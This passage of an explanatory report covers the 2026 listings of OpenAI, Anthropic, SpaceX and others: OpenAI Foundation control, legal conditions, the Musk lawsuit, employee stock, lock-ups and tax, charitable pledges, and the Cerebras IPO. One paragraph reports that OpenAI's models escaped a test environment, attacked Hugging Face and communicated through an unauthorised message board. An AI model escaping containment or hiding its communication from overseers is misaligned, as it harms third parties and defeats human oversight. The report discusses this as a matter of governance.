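| All shares | 1,000 million | 1,050 million |
| Foundation's shares | 223 million | 223 million |
| Foundation's stake | 22.3% | 21.2% |
| Value of that stake | $279 billion | $279 billion |
| Directors the Foundation appoints | all | all |

The Foundation's stake keeps its value because, although it is a smaller part of the company, the company now has an extra $62.5 billion in cash. The Foundation also still appoints the whole board, because that power does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns.

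Dilution matters more for the removal of directors. Other shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share has one vote, a dismissal that the Foundation opposed would have needed 90% of all the other votes in October 2025, and would need about 85% after the IPO in the table. It would need only 67% if the Foundation had sold all its shares. If Microsoft sided with the Foundation, other shareholders would find it almost impossible to dismiss a director, since the two together probably still own well over a third of the company.

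Even then, shareholders could only remove directors, and the Foundation that chose them would also choose their replacements. With nine directors on the company's board, investors could remove three a year. But a director who expects to lose a well-paid and prestigious seat may become more careful about offending investors.

A listing would also give the Foundation a public market for its shares. It has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but it started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Selling $25 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce its stake by two percentage points. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warn investors that the Foundation could sell all its shares and still control the board. Without shares, the Foundation would lose nothing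 by delaying a model, which would be an advantage for the mission, but it would also have fewer votes to defend a cautious director.

OpenAI's ownership could also change through a gift to the American government. OpenAI discussed giving it a 5% stake before the IPO, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Unlike IPO buyers, the government would pay nothing, so if OpenAI issued new shares for it, the value of every existing owner's stake would fall. The Foundation would lose about $14 billion at the same valuation. If the shares came from the Foundation instead, it would lose $62.5 billion and keep about 17% of the company. OpenAI has not said where the shares would come from.

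### Which conditions would bind a listed company

The California memorandum does not mention an IPO, and it ends only if the attorney general and the Foundation both agree in writing. Its conditions would therefore continue after a listing. But those two are the only parties to it, so it affects the company mainly through the company's charter, its contracts with the Foundation and the Foundation's control of the board.

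| Condition | Where it applies from | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints all directors | Company's charter | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Company's charter | The Foundation, the attorneys general and probably shareholders |
| The safety committee has an approval right | Contract between the Foundation and the company | The Foundation, under the attorneys general's supervision |
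| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or of the mission | California memorandum | California's attorney general |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | California memorandum | California's attorney general |

Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity". Anthropic has no equivalent, because only its shareholders can sue over its public benefit duties. OpenAI's shareholders will be able to bring such suits too, and a listing will lower the stake they need to sue.

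The attorneys general have less power than this suggests. California must be notified of a change of control but cannot veto it. To stop one, it would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission. The notice period begins only once the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but 21 days is very little time to review the sale of a trillion-dollar company. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N stock. The memorandum does not list this among the events that require notice, although it would probably count as a change of control.

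Directors can weigh shareholders' returns in decisions that fall outside "safety and security", so much also depends on what that term covers. Delaying a model that can hack into other companies is clearly a safety decision. Military contracts, lobbying against regulation and the pace of research are less clear. OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of the term nor the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right.

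The S-1 could settle several of these questions, but it is still confidential. Until OpenAI publishes it, outsiders cannot know what voting rights the public's shares will have, whether the charter will change before the IPO, or whether the Foundation and Microsoft plan to sell shares. Companies must file their charter and important contracts with an S-1, as Anthropic did.

Several state attorneys general have asked the SEC to make sure that OpenAI's filings disclose conflicts of interest and executives' dealings with the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*. Bracy and Aguilar, whose coalition represents more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, want the SEC to delay the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI has fully disclosed its governance risks. They also report that California's attorney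 general, in response to a records request, confirmed that an investigation of OpenAI was under way.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He sought $150 billion from the two men and from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Deseret News (2026), while The Decoder (2026) gives $134 billion. Either sum is larger than OpenAI's March funding round, so few investors would have wanted to buy shares before a verdict.

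The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal.

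The verdict removed the most immediate legal threat to a listing, and OpenAI announced its confidential filing three weeks later. But the jury did not decide whether the restructuring was lawful. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, and he told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a breach was strong. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company needed to restructure to compete.

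Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a finding of fact, and Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. If he won on the time limits, he would probably get a new trial on the charity claims rather than money. OpenAI could list while an appeal was pending, but would have to tell investors about it. The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from enforcing their own 2025 agreements.

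### Whether the Foundation would use its power

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If they thought the company was moving too fast, they would have to overrule decisions they had supervised themselves. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the power to appoint directors means little if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company.

OpenAI says the two boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both hear about the company's plans early. The Foundation could stay informed with far less overlap, because Kolter receives the same information as an observer, without owing any duty to shareholders.

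The attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. OpenAI filled that seat on 9 September with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been an Anthropic trustee until 2024. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, says this met the minimum requirement "but not the intent". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce to an acceptable level the risk of losing control of AI. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

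Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July run Nubank and BNY, which are both customers. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide who is independent. A listing would add the exchange's rules, though these might change little. A customer's chief executive can count as independent under Nasdaq's rules if the customer's payments stay below 5% of the company's revenue, a limit of about $1.75 billion a year for OpenAI.

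The Foundation's wealth creates a different conflict, because nearly all of it is in OpenAI. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the Foundation about $28 billion on paper. Anthropic's Trust owns no stake in the company's profits and would lose nothing in a similar case. OpenAI says the Foundation's shares align the Foundation's incentives with long-term growth, and a charity planning to make grants for decades need not worry about one bad quarter. The Foundation's directors also do not receive the money personally.

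The warrant is harder to defend, because it pays only if OpenAI's shares rise enormously in value. For example, a cautious plan that would make the shares eight times as valuable has the same average result as a risky plan with an even chance of making them 16 times as valuable or worthless, but the warrant can pay only under the risky plan. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

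The best evidence that the arrangement works is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. In October 2025 Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony counts against that claim, but he gave too little detail to show whether the delays hurt OpenAI.

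A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had noticed in May that agents were communicating through an unauthorised message board, and had resumed its tests days after they crashed an internal server. It said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

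In September the same group checked whether OpenAI was meeting all 20 of the attorneys general's conditions. It judged that OpenAI may have breached three and had clearly breached none, and it could only presume compliance with eight. It had earlier called the final restructuring "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal. Public Citizen wants the nonprofit dissolved and its assets given to new charities. It also objects that the structure protects the company from its shareholders, whereas Not For Private Gain worries that shareholders can remove directors who care too much about the mission.

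Scholarly support for the arrangement is narrower. Ellen Aprill of UCLA's law school argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity under tax law. If it did not, it would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. American law also generally stops private foundations and their insiders from owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Her conclusion therefore bears heavily on whether the Foundation can keep both its shares and its control, but it does not address how well that control will work.

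Foundations control some listed companies elsewhere. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns about 28% of the drug company's capital and has about 77% of the votes. In November 2025 it replaced the company's chair and six other directors, and its own chair became chair of the company's board. A foundation with a minority of the capital can evidently overrule a listed company's directors. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted because it wanted the business to change faster, while OpenAI's foundation may have to slow its business down.

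## What employees stood to gain, and when they could sell

The listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could make about 16,000 current and former employees millionaires and more than 20 billionaires. The research firm Sacra made this estimate for The New York Times, and NeoFeed reported it after SpaceX's IPO. The estimate excludes investors' gains.

An analyst making an estimate like this starts with the company's valuation, judges from its stock practices what share the staff own, and divides the value of that share by the number of current and former staff. If staff own 15% of a company worth $1 trillion, their stake is worth $150 billion, an average of $25 million for each of 6,000 people. But the number of millionaires depends on how unevenly the company handed out its stock, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

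The Daily Signal's *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses*, an opinion column, counts 4,257 people at Anthropic and about 4,400 at SpaceX with at least $1 million. It puts 3,000 of the Anthropic staff between $1 million and $9 million. Many people near the bottom of that range would not be millionaires after tax, which can take half of a stock award. Others were already millionaires from selling shares in earlier years. A fall in the share price before staff could sell would lower the count further.

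The column's estimates for Anthropic, on the other hand, now look too small. Under the company's prospectus, staff and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, 10% of what they held. They therefore had about 3.15 billion shares, options and stock units, worth roughly $260 billion at the IPO price before the cost of exercising the options. The column's ranges add up to only $207 billion, even if everybody is at the top of their range. The estimates were probably based on an earlier, lower valuation.

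### Options, stock units and profit units

Anthropic's staff may hold options, restricted stock units (RSUs), shares or a mixture. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide by the wealth adviser Aspiriant, warns that these can look similar on paper but have very different tax consequences.

An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's estimated value on the day the company grants the option. Someone with options at $2 gains $81 a share at Anthropic's IPO price of $83. Options at $90 would be worth exercising only if the shares rose above $90. Options therefore suit people who join early, when the fixed price is low. Those who buy their shares early and hold them long enough can also pay tax on much of their profit at the federal capital gains rate, which is well below the top rate on salary.

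An RSU costs the employee nothing, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls. The tax authorities treat the share as salary on the day the employee receives it. At a private company, this could leave staff owing tax on shares they cannot sell, so many private companies hand over the shares only once the employee has worked for a certain time and the company has listed or been sold. An employee who completed the required time years earlier may therefore receive all the shares, and owe the tax on them, at the IPO.

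Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI paid its staff in profit participation units, which were claims on its future profits. They were harder to value than shares, because their value depended on profits that OpenAI had not made and on the caps on investors' returns.

### One employee with 10,000 stock units

An engineer in California earns a salary of $300,000 and has 10,000 RSUs that turn into shares worth $83 each. This adds $830,000 to her taxable income for the year. Her employer keeps about 35% of the shares, or 3,500, and pays the tax authorities the value of those shares in cash, leaving her with 6,500.

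The 35% does not cover her tax bill. Employers generally withhold federal income tax on such awards at 22% up to $1 million, but her top federal rate is 37%. With state and payroll taxes, she owes about half of the $830,000, so she must pay about $124,500 more by April. If the shares fall 30% during the lock-up, they will be worth $58.10 each.

| | At $83 | At $58.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her 6,500 shares | $539,500 | $377,650 |
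| Tax she still owes | $124,500 | $124,500 |
| What she has left | $415,000 | $253,150 |

The share price fell by 30%, but her after-tax gain fell by 39%. Her total tax is based on the price on the day she received the shares, so it is still $415,000, or 71% of what her original 10,000 shares would now be worth. If she sells at a loss, she can deduct the loss from other investment gains, but from only $3,000 of her salary each year.

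She would have been safer if her employer had withheld half of the shares. She would then have had 5,000 shares and no further tax to pay, and the same fall would have left her with $290,500. But the employer would have needed more cash to pay her tax.

### Cash before the listing

Employees at all three companies could sell some shares long before an IPO. SpaceX offered this most regularly, with two tender offers a year, including the December 2025 sale. This let its staff buy houses without leaving the company or waiting for a listing. But staff who sold in July 2025 received $42.40 per share, adjusted for the later split, which was about a third of the price in early December 2026.

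OpenAI held fewer but larger sales. Its staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. The company also paid unusually well in stock. The Wall Street Journal put the average at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Because OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, private sales are still the main way for its staff to turn shares into cash.

Anthropic has held tender offers too. Together, the two AI companies let employees and early investors cash out roughly $14 billion over five years, according to *OpenAI Mints Over 300 Billion-Dollar Billionaires Before Its IPO*, Top Architect's summary of a report in The Information. ("Billionaires" in the title is probably a mistranslation.) The article describes the sales as a way to keep staff from leaving.

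Anthropic's accounts imply share-based pay of about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $200,000 for each of its 5,300 employees. These figures may be too low, because companies do not normally record the cost of RSUs that require a listing to vest until the listing happens.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of stock to charity. The company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. The match gives staff a reason to donate shares they might otherwise have sold. But other shareholders bear the cost, as The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* pointed out before the IPO.

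### SpaceX's staged lock-up

SpaceX divided its existing shareholders into groups that had to wait different lengths of time before selling. The first group, which probably includes most employees, had about 4.7 billion shares under a 180-day lock-up with many early releases. Some other holders had 1.8 billion shares under a longer lock-up. Musk agreed not to sell any of his 6.4 billion shares (including some options) for 366 days.

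The dates below count from 11 June, when SpaceX set its IPO price. The amounts are the maximum that SpaceX gave in its prospectus.

| Date | Shares released | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 August 2026 | 912 million | Second full trading day after the first results |
| 20 August to 9 October | 1.35 billion | Fixed dates |
| 22 and 24 October | 1.63 billion | Third-quarter results and a fixed date |
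| 8 December | 798 million | End of the 180 days |
| Early 2027 to summer 2027 | 1.76 billion | Results and fixed dates, for the longer lock-up |
| 12 June 2027 | 6.4 billion | End of Musk's lock-up |

The August release more than doubled the number of shares that could trade. By early December, the lock-up had ended for up to 3.9 billion shares. Together with the 639 million from the IPO, that made about a third of the company publicly tradable, up from 5%.

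SpaceX would have released another 456 million shares for sale in August if the stock had closed at least 30% above the IPO price, at $175.50 or more, on five of the ten trading days before its results. The stock was trading far below that, so staff had to wait until December to sell those shares. This kind of condition protects the market from extra selling when demand is weak, but it also keeps employees from selling while the price falls.

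### Anthropic's staged lock-up

Before its listing, Anthropic considered lock-ups longer than the usual 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It eventually applied a longer lock-up to its co-founders and let its staff begin selling immediately.

| Date | Shares released | Main holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
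| 15 December | 303 million | Larger holders |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Larger holders |
| 19 January and 2 February | 353 million each | Larger holders |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Includes another 35% of employees' shares |
| By 17 May | Most remaining shares | Most holders, and 29% of the founders' shares |
| By 18 November | The rest | The founders |

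Most of the share numbers come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but the employees' 35% and the founders' 29% come from Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) notes that the releases are subject to caps and other conditions. The last two releases can also come early, after the first-quarter and third-quarter results of 2027.

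Only the release on 19 November has happened so far. The 315 million shares were worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Nobody outside the company knows how many staff sold, because ordinary employees, unlike directors and senior officers, don't have to report their trades. Novaknown found no open-market sales by directors or officers in the first week.

The engineer with 10,000 RSUs could have sold at most 1,000 shares on the first day. At the closing price of $97.17, they would have brought in about $97,000, less than the $124,500 she still owed in tax. If Anthropic reports its 2026 results by the end of March, she can sell more before the bill is due, but more than half of her shares will stay locked until spring.

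Employees also face limits after a lock-up ends. They may not trade while they know something important that the company has not made public, and most companies let staff sell only in the weeks after quarterly results. Preset selling plans, which Anthropic considered for its staff, ease these limits. An employee chooses future dates and amounts while they have no inside information, and a broker sells on those dates even if the employee has since learned some.

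### What releases do to the price

Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, argues that Anthropic's shares may struggle simply because so many more will become available. The 1.6 billion shares due for release by 2 February, including those on the first day, would raise the number that can trade from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion. The release on 15 December alone is about six times as large as the estimated purchases by funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index, which Anthropic joins six days later.

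Academic research supports a milder version of this argument. In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups and found that share prices fell an average of 1.5% more than the market over the three days around expiry. Trading volume rose about 40% and stayed higher. The effects were larger at companies with venture capital backing, whose investors often want to cash out.

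Even a small average fall is odd, because the prospectus gives the dates when lock-ups end and traders could sell in advance. One explanation is that betting against a new stock is expensive when few of its shares are available to borrow. Another is that insiders sell more than the market expects. Neither means that prices must collapse whenever a lock-up ends.

Up to 2.3 billion SpaceX shares came off lock-up between 6 August and 9 October, yet the price was about 18% higher on 20 October than on 4 August. The price fell after the much larger October releases, though investors had other worries by then. People can sell once their shares are released, but many who expect further gains will keep them.

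For an employee, the price over six months matters much more than a dip of a few per cent around a release date. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, leaving employees who held on worse off, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Waiting has paid off so far at Anthropic, where staff who sold at the first day's close received about 20% less than the closing price on 3 December. But people whose salary and savings depend on the same company have good reason to sell some shares even when they expect the price to rise.

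### The giving

On the day of Anthropic's debut, TechCrunch estimated that the company's charitable commitments could be worth $156 billion at a share price of about $95. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that this total combines the company's Public Benefit Fund, shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matches. The total does not include the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the IPO price.

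| Source | Approximate number of shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges and matches | 800 million | $66 billion | $97 billion |
| Founders' pledge | 1.3 billion | $112 billion | $160 billion |

The founders' pledge is the largest amount and the least certain. In its S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price, and that value roughly doubled in under six weeks with no increase in what was promised.

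Anthropic has already put shares equal to 5% of its fully diluted total at the end of June into the Public Benefit Fund. That makes this commitment firmer than the founders' pledge, but Anthropic owns the fund and has published no timetable for giving the money away. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

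Anthropic's board can also add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the IPO price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make the first addition at about $124.50 a share, which the shares came close to on 3 December. At that price, 2% of the company would be worth about $45 billion, and adding it to the fund would dilute existing shareholders.

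The employees' programme is the closest to producing donations. About half of the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion. Anthropic has written terms for these matches and already records them as an expense, so they are much firmer than a statement of intent. But AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

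Much of this money may then go into donor-advised funds. Donors get a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later, and the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones. Adam Nash also expects them to give faster, though he runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic.

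Anthropic's dollar commitments are far smaller and easier to check. It has pledged $50 million to a fund for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to a food bank and three other local recipients.

### Housing, taxes and new companies

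Quartz's *From soaring home prices to philanthropy and unexpected industries* described a wave of AI wealth changing San Francisco in June, the month of SpaceX's IPO, before either of the city's large AI companies had listed. SpaceX's new millionaires were probably not the cause, because many of them worked near its offices in Hawthorne, in southern California. High salaries, tender offers and purchases by people who expected to become rich are better explanations.

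Earlier listings suggest that IPO wealth raises local house prices. *Cash to Spend*, by Barney Hartman-Glaser, Mark Thibodeau and Jiro Yoshida, found that prices rose near the headquarters of Californian companies when they went public. The effect could be larger in San Francisco, because Anthropic's staff hold far more stock than staff at a typical company in such a study and the city builds few homes. But the effect will be hard to separate from that of AI salaries, and most of the stock is still locked up.

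Gioino (2026) wrote in July that wealth advisers were bracing for newly rich clients to arrive within a short period. The engineer with 10,000 RSUs would owe California nearly $100,000 in tax on them, and at the same rate the state would collect about $1.2 billion on every $10 billion of stock income.

States should be careful about spending such money in advance. California's 2012 budget included about $1.9 billion in taxes from Facebook's IPO, but Facebook's shares had lost about 40% of their value by the time many employees received theirs. California could have the same problem with Anthropic employees who hold options or sell shares in 2027, because their tax will depend on the share price at the time.

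It is too early to say how many people will leave Anthropic or SpaceX because of the listings. In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), a study using American census data, Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie found that a successful IPO led more employees to leave for startups but did not change the number leaving for established companies. Money from their shares probably made the risk easier to take. If that holds here, most departures should come after the large releases of spring 2027, although staff with many unvested shares will have a reason to stay.

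### Wealth and safety warnings

An employee whose savings are in their company's shares may hesitate to report something that could lower the price. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found evidence of this in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016). Companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while misreporting their accounts, and the misreporting companies that granted more were less likely to face whistle-blower complaints. The study is about accounting rather than AI safety, but the financial incentive is similar.

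In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back vested equity. Kokotajlo's choice shows that some people will speak despite the financial risk, but others had signed, and outsiders cannot know what they would otherwise have said.

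Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer who has sold $5 million of shares can afford to resign, but one whose $5 million is still locked up has to worry about both her job and the share price. The pressure to keep quiet should therefore be strongest during the lock-up and weaken as staff sell. At Anthropic, it should be greatest in the months up to May 2027, when the company's models may be improving very quickly.

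Pledging shares to charity does not entirely remove this pressure. An employee who plans to give everything to malaria prevention still wants the shares to be worth as much as possible, and with a three-for-one match, the charity loses four times as much from a fall in the price as it would without the match. She may reasonably think that a warning about a model is worth the loss, but she has an unselfish reason to delay the warning as well as a selfish one.

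Anthropic's directors may also own shares. Novaknown reports that Chris Liddell, who was on the board's safety and risk committee in October, bought 60,240 shares in the IPO for about $5 million. He now stands to lose money if his committee delays a model and the share price falls, though directors commonly buy shares to show confidence in a company, and his purchase was public.

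## The other technology companies waiting to list in 2026

Early in 2026 The Information counted at least eight American startups, smaller than SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had filed for an IPO, begun talking to bankers about one or told their staff to expect one, perhaps that year. Their investors had been short of cash since 2022, because few startups had listed or been acquired.

Of the 17 unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) that went public in 2025, 14 did so below their highest private valuation, according to *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class*, a PitchBook note (Stanford, 2026).

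| Company | Business | Valuation, early 2026 | Stage, early 2026 | Latest reported status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Databricks | Data and AI software | $134 billion | Interested, no date | Private, in talks at $225 billion (November) |
| Canva | Design software | $42 billion | Interested, no date | Private, listing expected in 2027 (September) |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $23 billion | Filed confidentially | Listed in May |
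| Kraken | Cryptocurrency exchange | $20 billion | Filed confidentially | Not listed by mid-March |
| Discord | Chat app | $14.7 billion | Filed confidentially | Not listed by mid-March |
| Crusoe | AI data centres and cloud | over $10 billion | Possible candidate | Private (early 2026) |
| Verkada | Security cameras | $5.8 billion | Possible candidate | Private (early 2026) |
| Motive | Technology for vehicle fleets | $2.9 billion | Filed publicly | Not listed by mid-March |
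| Fervo Energy | Geothermal power | $2.9 billion | Filed confidentially | Listed in May |
| Strava | Fitness app | $2.2 billion | Filed confidentially | Not listed by mid-March |

Stanford had expected Kraken, Discord and Strava to list in the first quarter. A company that files confidentially can shelve its plans without announcing it, so silence may mean a delay or a cancellation.

Crusoe may have delayed its listing. According to 中财网's *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026), Kristen Grippi of the investment bank Evercore said in early December that cloud companies still waiting to list had only postponed, and would look for other funding if the stock market stayed volatile. She was describing the sector rather than Crusoe.

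### Databricks decides to wait

Databricks, which makes software that companies use to store and analyse their data, is the clearest case of a company putting off its listing because of larger ones. In early June its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, called 2026 "a terrible year to go public", as Dina (2026) reported in *Databricks CEO*. His reason was that SpaceX and other much larger companies would be listing at the same time. He told investors privately that Databricks might list in 2027 at the earliest, according to 许's *AI数据巨头Databricks寻求新一轮融资，估值剑指1750亿美元，IPO或推迟至明年*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information.

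Databricks lost little by waiting to list. It had generated cash over the previous year, and in August it raised $5 billion privately at a valuation of $190 billion, 42% more than at the start of the year. Its run-rate revenue had passed $7 billion, according to *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November it was in early talks to raise several billion dollars more at a valuation of $225 billion.

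Ghodsi's explanation had changed by then. He still promised that Databricks would go public, but said there was "just too much up and down" during AI's transition, which distracted companies (Dina, 2026, *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*). Both reasons may be true. But a company that can raise billions privately at a rising price has little need to list in any year, so the giants probably determined when Databricks made a decision that was already easy.

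### Cerebras

Cerebras makes an AI chip about the size of a dinner plate, 58 times as large as the leading graphics processor. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, and an AI system loses time passing data between them. Cerebras makes a single chip from the wafer, so more of the data moves within the chip, which is much faster.

Cerebras first filed publicly for an IPO in September 2024. An American national security review of an investment by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, delayed the listing. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and filed again in early 2026.

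In its second attempt to list, Cerebras first offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125, which would have raised at most $3.5 billion. Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026) reports that investors ordered more than 20 times the shares available, and that the company raised its range to $150–160, then sold 30 million shares at $185. The sale was the largest American IPO of the year until SpaceX's. The fully diluted valuation was $56.4 billion, about 110 times the company's 2025 revenue of $510 million.

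Cerebras paid its banks 2.35% of the offering, according to its final prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), while SpaceX paid 0.67%. Holders of Cerebras's Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each, kept about 99.2% of the votes.

Two related customers in the United Arab Emirates supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, with 62% coming from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and 24% from G42, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. The university also owed more than three-quarters of the company's unpaid invoices at the end of the year. G42 had supplied 85% of revenue in 2024, according to PolicyRisk, so Cerebras reduced its dependence on G42 mainly by selling to a related customer.

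Investors were betting that OpenAI would change this. In January 2026 Cerebras had announced a multi-year deal to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing for more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

| 2026 | Cerebras share price | Change from the IPO price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 May, IPO | $185.00 | |
| 14 May, first close | $311.07 | +68% |
| August, before results | about $263 | +42% |
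| 12 November, close | about $98 | -47% |
| 13 November, during trading | about $114 | -38% |

The first close is from Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026). The August gain is from 杨's *Cerebras大跌！硬件营收意外下滑，“挑战英伟达”之路遇需求波动*. The price beside it is based on the assumption that 杨 measured the gain from the IPO price.

On the first day, Cerebras seemed to have priced its shares much too low, because selling the 30 million shares at the closing price would have raised another $3.8 billion. Six months later, investors who had paid the offer price of $185 had lost almost half their money, and those who had bought at the first day's close had lost 69%. A large first-day gain is therefore poor evidence that a company could have charged more for its shares without upsetting its investors.

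Cerebras's shares fell 14% after its August results, which showed hardware sales of $54.1 million, 23% less than a year earlier. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that large hardware orders naturally fluctuated. By November the company had also fallen behind on deliveries to OpenAI, and Feldman blamed industry-wide shortages of land and power. Investors were worried about AI spending in general, and they became more worried when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that week.

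Cerebras shares recovered in November after the company raised its 2026 sales forecast to $940–960 million and reported an unexpected adjusted profit of $29.8 million, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). Under standard accounting rules, Cerebras still lost 67 cents a share. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of the difference to $155.1 million of share-based pay.

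Cloud and other services, the part of the business that includes the OpenAI deal, brought in two-thirds of revenue in the third quarter. Cerebras is becoming less dependent on the Emirates, but more dependent on a customer that expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and has had trouble completing its own funding round. (It has also signed deals with Amazon and Microsoft, which should help.)

### Zhipu and MiniMax

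Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, began trading in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic listed. They were the first publicly traded companies whose main business is making large AI models.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day of trading | 8 January | 9 January |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Amount raised | about $560 million | about $620 million |
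| Revenue in 2024 | about $43 million | $30.5 million |
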